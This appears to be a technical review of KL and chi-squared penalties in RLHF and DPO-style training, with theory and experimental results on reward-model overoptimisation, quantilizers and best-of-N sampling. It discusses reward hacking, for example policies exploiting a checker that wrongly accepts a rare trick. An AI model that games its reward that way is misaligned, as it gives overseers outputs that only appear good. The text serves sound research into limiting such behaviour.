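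The catch is that this loss includes the chi-squared penalty. As Zhao and colleagues explain, such a strong penalty keeps both the optimal and the learned policy close to the reference, so the learner has an easier target. Coverage returns when we ask about true reward. For the pure chi-squared penalty, the loss bound gives a shortfall against π° of at most

ε/(2β) + (β/2)·(C_π° − 1).

With the best β this equals √((C_π° − 1)·ε), which is half the bound from the pessimism argument. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method that relies on a given reward model can guarantee a shortfall below ¼·√(C·ε) when C is at least 16. The chi-squared penalty's worst-case guarantee is therefore within a factor of four of the best possible.

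### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty from a different starting point. They assume only that the learned and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ on the reference policy's behaviour. Measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations under the reference. Then for every policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·(learned gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)).

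This is because the standardised learned reward equals ρ times the standardised true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a leftover term with mean 0 and variance 1, and by Cauchy–Schwarz the policy can raise that term's average by at most √χ².

If ρ = 0.9 and χ² = 4, a learned gain of 1.5 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of 0.70. A learned gain of 0.8 guarantees nothing, because the right side is negative. The theorem certifies an improvement only when the right side is positive, and Laidlaw and colleagues are clear that it does not promise one in general. At the 27 nats or more that Song and colleagues measured in their summarisation runs, the subtracted term would be at least 320,000 standard deviations, so the bound could never certify such a policy.

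For tasks with several steps, χ² here compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action. Comparing only their action probabilities at each step can miss a large change. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference by that measure, but moved patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers once, the two comparisons are the same.

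In their experiments, chi-squared did only modestly better than KL. In an RLHF test with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the median score over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, each at its best coefficient. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, larger than the gap between the two medians. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The best chi-squared variant beat the best KL variant in three of the four other environments and lost in the fourth, a simulation of pandemic policy. Chi-squared also performed well over a wider range of coefficients, which matters when nobody can measure the true reward.

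The Cauchy–Schwarz step requires only a finite variance, so it also limits the damage from many heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier Pareto example, where the variance is finite, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.00019 nats raised the average learned reward by 10 points. That policy has a chi-squared divergence of about 44 million. A chi-squared limit of 0.1 would allow an increase of at most 0.27 points. Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for Rényi penalties of any order above 1, but they assume that the tails decay at least exponentially in some positive power of the reward, which excludes the Pareto distribution.

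### Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling

Some methods put a hard limit on the ratio instead of a penalty. Jessica Taylor proposed one, the *quantilizer*, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it works: rank the actions of a base distribution by expected utility, then pick one at random from the top 10%, or whatever fraction q the designer has chosen. The density ratio is 1/q for actions in the top fraction and zero for the rest. For any harm c(y) that is never negative,

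E_π[c] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)·c] ≤ (1/q)·E_ref[c].

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if the designer knows nothing about the harm. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million accident to at most one in 100,000. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is log 10, or 2.3 nats, but a policy limited only by that KL divergence could make the accident happen 20% of the time. Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility.

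The guarantee depends on the base distribution being safe. MIRI also says that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. The limit multiplies with each choice, so ten successive choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

Best-of-N sampling has a hard limit too. A response can win only if it is among the N samples, so its density ratio is at most N. In the best-of-N paper, Huang and colleagues show that this limit is hard to set well. Up to constants, the shortfall against a policy with coverage constant C is at most

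R·C·log(R/√ε)/N + √(N·ε).

Best-of-N may miss the good responses when N is small, and it finds responses that the reward model overrates when N is large. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(1/3) when C is moderate, compared with √ε for a chi-squared penalty. At ε = 10⁻⁶ these are 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-N matches the √ε rate if the *maximum* density ratio of the comparison policy is small, not just the average.

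Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the chi-squared optimal policy without any training.

1. Draw N responses from the reference, score them, and find the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1.
2. Draw responses again, accepting each with probability proportional to max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), and return the first one accepted.

The ratio never exceeds 1 + R/β, so about R/β samples are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The KL optimal policy can require exp(R/β) samples. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, R/β is 10 and exp(R/β) is about 22,000. Once N is large enough, drawing more samples cannot push the shortfall above the theorem's bound.

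Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on school mathematics, competition mathematics, and college-level mathematics and chemistry questions, with four reward models and Phi-3-Mini as the reference. It had higher average accuracy than best-of-N in 8 of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many differences were within the margin of error. The clearest gain came with the smallest reward model on school mathematics, where best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference and the new method raised it by 0.9%. The comparison gave the new method an advantage, because it used its best β in each case while best-of-N always used 8,192 samples. They suspect that the gains were small because answers to these questions are either right or wrong. For such tasks, the average and maximum density ratios of the ideal policy are equal, and best-of-N is already nearly optimal.

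### What the stronger penalties cost

A ceiling on the density ratio also limits how often the policy can give good responses. Suppose a response with a reference probability of 1% deserves a reward of 1 and every other response deserves 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives that response 99.6% of the time under KL and 10.9% of the time under chi-squared. Reaching 50% under chi-squared requires β = 0.02. If the good response has a reference probability of one in a million, reaching 50% requires β = 2×10⁻⁶, and the bound on overoptimisation, ε/(2β), is then small only if ε is far below β. Some of this restriction is unavoidable, because the lower bound of ¼·√(C·ε) applies to every method. But if the reward model is right about the rare response, the restriction prevents a real improvement.

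The conflict is sharper for language models. Song and colleagues' summarisation policies had average density ratios of at least 5×10¹¹. If rewards have a range of 1, the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty can reach an average that high only if β is below 2×10⁻¹².

Long responses also make the divergence difficult to measure. For the earlier policy that slightly prefers one of two words at each of 1,000 tokens, half of the average density ratio comes from responses the policy produces roughly once in 100,000 attempts, so an estimate from a few hundred samples will almost always be far too low. χPO avoids this estimate by computing ratios only for the labelled responses. Even so, a labelled response with a ratio of e²⁰ has an implied reward of 24 million at β = 0.05. If its partner's ratio is ordinary, clipping cuts the difference between their implied rewards to 2R, and the pair stops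 influencing training.

The ideal β depends on both the reward error and the coverage of the comparison policy. Setting β from the amount of data alone replaces √C with C in χPO's guarantee, which makes the bound ten times larger when C = 100. Huang and colleagues show that an ideal β exists for policies built from a class of reward models, but they do not know how to find it from data. Penalising the square root of the divergence, as Laidlaw and colleagues do, removes the dependence on coverage. If training maximises E_π[r̂] − √(C_π·ε), the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives a shortfall of at most 2·√(C_π°·ε) against every comparator at once. The coefficient √ε depends only on the reward model's accuracy under the reference.

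Later work has mostly treated the mixed penalty as an option. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) presents a method that learns from numerical ratings as well as comparisons, and derives a version that combines KL and chi-squared terms. This version keeps the KL term even though chi-squared is the stronger penalty.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation a "last-resort hedge" that limits how far a policy can move without fixing the faulty reward, and recommends correcting the reward instead. It also notes that some recent large-scale training with rule-based rewards uses no KL penalty. The criticism applies only partly to the chi-squared penalty, which turns the learned reward into a cautious estimate of the true one. But the estimate is crude because the chi-squared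 penalty, like the KL penalty and unlike KL-PCB, does not depend on how many labels a response has received.

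## Evidence from training language models

Most controlled tests of these ideas use one task, summarising Reddit posts. The TL;DR dataset contains posts, human-written summaries, and about 93,000 pairs of summaries in which a person has marked the better one. Researchers train small models on it, typically from the Pythia family with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and use a stronger model to judge the results. A trained model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons it wins.

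### Adding an on-policy KL term to DPO

Song and colleagues designed hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) to add the reverse KL measurement that DPO lacks. At each step, HyPO computes the usual DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy, computes their log density ratios, and uses these to reduce the KL. The new responses need no labels or reward model.

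The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds. GPT-4 judged summaries of 600 posts. The last column applies the rule that the average density ratio is at least exp(KL).

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) | Average density ratio, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 | 3×10¹⁹ |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 | 6×10¹¹ |
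| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 | 9×10²⁹ |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 | 2×10²¹ |

KL falls by far more than it varies between seeds. The improvement in win rate is less certain for the 1.4B model, where the gap of 4.3 points is only about twice its standard error. The 6.1-point gap for the 2.8B model is clearer.

The added term had a weight of 0.0001, so a KL of 45 nats adds only 0.0045 to the loss, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69 per pair. If such a small penalty can reduce the KL by 18 nats, the labelled pairs probably do little to determine how far the policy drifts, as the theory predicts for DPO.

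HyPO closes only part of the gap to on-policy RLHF. Song and colleagues acknowledge that its win rate is still below those published for PPO. It also took four to five hours to train, compared with one to two for DPO.

A second experiment trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, the win rate adjusted for response length was 26.0% for the starting model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09. Averages over five knowledge and reasoning tests differed by less than half a point.

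These chat results are weaker evidence about KL, because HyPO also had a length penalty that DPO lacked. The penalty added 0.02 per token to the log density ratio, so a 500-token answer was penalized as if its log ratio were 10 nats higher. Song and colleagues did not test the two penalties separately, and they report no KL values for these runs.

### Far outside the guarantees

The KL values in the table are totals for a whole summary. Song and colleagues state that they optimise the KL of complete responses, and the values would be implausibly large as per-token averages. An average of 45 nats per token would mean the reference typically gives the policy's chosen token a probability below 10⁻¹⁹. Summaries have at most 53 tokens, so a total of 27 nats averages at least half a nat per token.

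At these distances, the guarantees from earlier sections are useless. With an average density ratio of 6×10¹¹, guaranteeing an average reward error below 0.1 requires a mean squared error of about 2×10⁻¹⁴ under the reference. The guarantee for bounded errors does not use density ratios, but it requires an even smaller reference error. If no single error exceeds one point, guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.5 at 27 nats requires a reference error near 10⁻⁴⁸.

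The worst-case examples also apply at the β of 0.05 that Song and colleagues used in these runs. A policy is exactly optimal for its own implied reward, so a KL of 44.9 nats requires implied rewards that span at least 0.05·44.9 = 2.2 points. With that range and 92,900 pairs, an overrated response too rare to appear in the data can dominate the policy at any β below about 0.2.

Yet such models improve a great deal. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, a Pythia 1.4B model won 26% of comparisons with human-written summaries after supervised fine-tuning and 50% after DPO. One reason is probably that much of the drift is harmless, such as slight preferences between equally good words. The guarantees have to cover the worst case, in which all of the drift goes towards the reward model's mistakes.

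### χPO and DPO at different settings

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the same task, with Pythia 1B as the model and GPT-4o as the judge. They varied β and the number of epochs (passes through the data). The table shows win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
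| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

DPO and χPO perform equally well at β = 0.05 and one epoch, which Huang and colleagues regard as the standard setup for DPO. DPO gets much worse with longer training or a smaller β, and at β = 0.005 it loses almost every comparison. χPO loses far less often, and its policies stay closer to the reference in KL at the same β.

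However, the mixed penalty in χPO is stronger than KL at the same β, so DPO would gain some of χPO's advantage at β = 0.005 by using a larger β. The table shows that χPO is less sensitive to bad settings, which is valuable when nobody can measure the true reward, but not that it gives better summaries than DPO at the same KL.

Between one and four epochs, χPO lost 8.5 points at β = 0.05 but none at β = 0.005. This does not fit the theory well, because the theoretical error from overoptimisation grows as β shrinks. However, the theorem describes a policy that fits the labelled pairs as well as possible, and a few epochs of training may not get close to that fit.

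### Does coverage explain the advantage of on-policy training?

Song and colleagues suggest that coverage could explain why on-policy RLHF often beats DPO in practice. A month earlier, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had tested a version of that explanation in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*.

In the experiments, an 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and its choices counted as the truth. This "golden" model relabelled four public datasets, two on helpfulness and chat, one on summarisation and one on harmlessness. A 770-million-parameter proxy preference model then learned from the new labels. Offline training used the IPO loss to fit a policy directly to the labelled pairs. On-policy training used the same loss, but on pairs that the current policy generated and the proxy labelled.

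With both on-policy and offline training, the win rate first rose with KL and then fell. On-policy training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. This held even though the offline results came from a search over several learning rates, values of β and training lengths, while the on-policy runs used one fixed setting.

To test coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every labelled response pair from an on-policy run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline, so that the data differed only in order. On three datasets this barely improved on ordinary offline training, but on the fourth, from Chatbot Arena, it came close to the on-policy result. Slight shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply as the order became more random.

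The shuffled data covered a good policy well. It contained responses from about 4,000 successive policies in equal shares, so the policy that produced the last batch had a density ratio of at most about 4,000 relative to the mixture. Offline training on this data still failed to recover a policy of similar quality. This rules out the explanation that offline methods fail only because they lack examples of good responses. The result is compatible with Song and colleagues' theorem that DPO and IPO need coverage of every policy they might return, which is a much stronger condition than coverage of one good policy.

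A second test supports the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues generated pairs from the final on-policy models, which had high win rates, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model. In terms of density ratios, the data covered an excellent policy but not the starting model, so the pairs contained little information about the responses that the policy being trained was producing. Data generated by a policy close to the starting model did help.

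### Rewards that are easier to learn than policies

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that a reward model trained on a set of labels contains no information beyond what is in the labels and the pretrained network, and that sampling from the policy adds none. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO return the same policies, whatever the coverage of the data, if reward models and policies can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

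Experiments do not support this. The paper used the DPO loss for both kinds of training, with the same starting model and the same human labels. For on-policy training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a training pair. GPT-4o compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones.

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
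|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two epochs | 52.2% | |
| On-policy DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| On-policy DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

The paper favours the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn an accurate reward from fewer labels than it needs to learn a good policy directly. On-policy training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all policies.

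In the paper's experiments, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of up to 25 summaries about as well as a 6.9-billion one, even when a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote the summaries. Ordinary reward models also predicted held-out human choices better than the rewards implied by DPO policies of the same size. At 1.4 billion parameters, the ordinary reward model gave the human choice an average likelihood of 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the DPO policy's implied reward.

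The paper accepts that weak control of the reverse KL is a contributing factor, but gives three reasons why it cannot be the whole explanation. HyPO did not catch up with PPO, SimPO does well on several benchmarks without an explicit reference penalty, and both kinds of training in the table used the same regulariser. The last reason is the strongest, although that comparison does not hold coverage constant, because the offline pairs came from a wide variety of models and the on-policy pairs came from the policy itself.

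Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the source of the offline pairs matters. When the fine-tuned 1.4B model wrote all the offline pairs and GPT-4o labelled them, offline DPO reached a win rate of 56.8% and on-policy training from the same model reached 58.8%. The gap was 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 when the offline pairs came from other models. A further round of on-policy training, starting from the DPO policy, raised the win rate to 65.2%. Switching to GPT-4o's labels may explain some of the difference between the two experiments, since GPT-4o was also the judge.

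To remove the supposed advantage of judging over writing, the paper then limited summaries to two words, which should make writing one about as simple as judging one. On-policy training then scored only 1.3 points higher than offline DPO (23.2% against 21.9%). However, two-word summaries also leave much less room for extreme density ratios, so the coverage explanation predicts a smaller gap too.

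A test with full-length summaries avoids this problem by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match a hidden human-written one. Predicting this score exactly would require knowing the hidden summaries, so judging a summary is no simpler than writing one. On-policy training again gave no improvement, scoring 0.352 against 0.354. This supports the paper's hypothesis more directly, although a reward model that had learned little about ROUGE-L would give the same result.

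The two explanations overlap, because the feature-based coverage conditions described earlier allow accurate extrapolation when the reward is simple. If rewards for summaries are simple, as the results with small reward models suggest, that would also help explain why policies still improve at a KL divergence of tens of nats from the reference.

### True reward as the KL grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment on overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL and then fell. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that a policy could reach at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that KL.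 In their setup, therefore, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warned that this result could depend on their settings.

That finding agrees with the theory, in which the KL penalty limits the damage only by limiting how far the policy moves.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation in these methods can begin before the first epoch ends. Huang and colleagues also saw this in their longer comparison, where DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch, while χPO's kept improving before levelling off.

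Tang and colleagues measured the mechanism more directly. As the on-policy model moved away from the original data, they checked how often the proxy agreed with the golden model on the policy's latest response pairs. The proxy was more accurate than any policy used as a classifier, but its accuracy on these pairs declined during training, as we would expect from the density-ratio argument. The decline was gradual, though, and far less severe than the worst case for policies so far from the original data.

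Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. Their model assumes that each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. A share p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in average true reward is then at most

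σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the square-root limit for light-tailed rewards described earlier. The other part comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the labels give no information about any other response. Even a perfect ranking of these can only be used to find the best among them, and the highest of m independent normal rewards averages at most σ·√(2·log m) above the mean.

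In this model, a KL above log(1 + 2pM) has no benefit. For the 92,900 pairs in Song and colleagues' experiment, that threshold is 12 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, and 5 nats if one in a thousand is. DPO reached 45 nats and HyPO reached 27. The comparison is rough, because real rewards are not independent across responses and some of the measured KL is probably harmless drift in wording. Still, it is consistent with HyPO having a 40% lower KL than DPO without a lower win rate.

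Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and varied M between 600 and 300,000. The peak was the highest gold score reached when the proxy picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to a new prompt. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

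More labels therefore brought steeply diminishing returns. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, M grows 500-fold but √(log M) grows by only 40%. The exact form of the curve is less certain, since log M alone explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fitted slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better with noiseless labels.

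None of these experiments involved training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also approximated the Gibbs policy, but they did so by reweighting the same 8,192 responses. Neither best-of-N nor reweighting can make a response more than 8,192 times as likely as it was, or use one too rare to appear in the sample. The experiments cover KL values up to about 8 nats for best-of-N and 9 for reweighting, so they cannot test for failures that depend on rarer responses. They show that reward models improve predictably with more data when responses stay within that range.

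### The same KL with different results

The theory also implies that a KL value alone is not enough to determine how much damage optimisation has done, because two policies can have the same KL divergence from the reference policy while only one of them has shifted towards outputs that the reward model overrates.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary KL-penalised RLHF with a version that rewards varied output instead of closeness to the reference model. It used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Under a well-tuned KL penalty, the KL rose quickly at first and then slowly, and training stayed stable.

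Without the reference penalty, the KL of the 1B and 6.9B models grew roughly linearly, and neither model collapsed immediately. The 2.8B model overoptimised severely at similar KL values. A KL limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another, and developers have to find each model's limit by measuring something closer to the true reward.

This controlled comparison supports keeping a penalty when a learned reward model supplies the score. It does not isolate the effect of the reverse KL, because the alternative both removes the reference and adds a reward for variety.

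### Training without a KL penalty

Many recent models learn from rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Some large runs of this kind succeed without a KL penalty, which at first seems to contradict the case for one.

A short calculation shows why the two situations differ. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and a share a of the reference policy's responses pass. The Gibbs policy then multiplies the probability of each passing response by

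exp(1/β) / (1 − a + a·exp(1/β)),

which is less than 1/a however small β is. If the reference passes 20% of the time, no density ratio exceeds 5 and the KL stays below 1.6 nats. With a graded reward, by contrast, the policy can keep moving towards ever rarer responses with slightly higher scores.

The checker's mistakes also matter less on easy problems. Suppose it wrongly accepts a trick that the reference model produces once in a million attempts. If the reference model solves the problem 20% of the time, the limiting Gibbs policy uses the trick in about 5 of every million responses. If the reference model solves it only once in a million attempts, the policy uses the trick in half of its responses. Dropping the penalty is therefore safest when the checker is accurate and the reference model already succeeds fairly often.

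Real training may behave differently from this limit. Without a penalty, the objective does not favour the policy closest to the reference over others that satisfy it equally well, such as one that repeats a single passing response.

A successful run without a KL penalty does not show that the penalty was unnecessary, unless the developer also reports a matching run with one. Small learning rates and short training also keep a policy near its starting point, so the KL can stay small without the penalty. Benchmark scores reveal little about rare failures, and developers may choose which runs to publish.

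In runs that use a KL penalty, the value of β means little without the range of the rewards, and a measured KL means little without the response length and the estimation method. Two stated values of β may not be comparable either, because β does not measure the same thing in every loss. Tang and colleagues used β = 0.1 in an IPO loss, while Song and colleagues used β = 0.05 in a DPO loss.

### Estimating and clipping the KL

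Training estimates the KL from sampled responses, and the usual estimate is the average of their log density ratios. Its average value is correct, but a program that simply differentiates it gets the wrong gradient. For a response y drawn from the policy, the gradient of log π(y) averages to zero, so the penalty would have no systematic effect. The correct gradient is

E_π[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))·∇log π(y)].

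HyPO obtains the gradient of the reverse KL penalty by treating the log ratio as a fixed weight during each update. Tang, Chen and He cite earlier evidence that several common KL estimators have biased gradients, so two runs with the same stated β may apply different penalties in practice.

Clipping the log ratio at a threshold τ could remove most of the penalty at the distances in Song and colleagues' experiment. If the log ratio averages 27 nats and τ is 5, the clipped version understates the KL by at least 22 nats. At β = 0.05, this makes the penalty at least 1.1 reward points too small.

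Tang, Chen and He derive a rule for choosing τ that balances this error against sampling noise. The share of responses to clip is

2·[√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nk))],

where n is the number of prompts, k the number of responses per prompt, and 1 − δ the confidence level. With 512 prompts, four responses each and 95% confidence, the rule clips the 20% of responses with the largest log ratios. With a hundred times as many prompts, it clips only 2%.

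The rule minimises an upper bound on how far the measured objective can be from the true one for a given policy. It does not account for how clipping changes the policy that training finds, and Tang, Chen and He describe it as a heuristic when the same samples also determine τ. Clipping affects the responses with the largest density ratios, where an unclipped penalty would be strongest.
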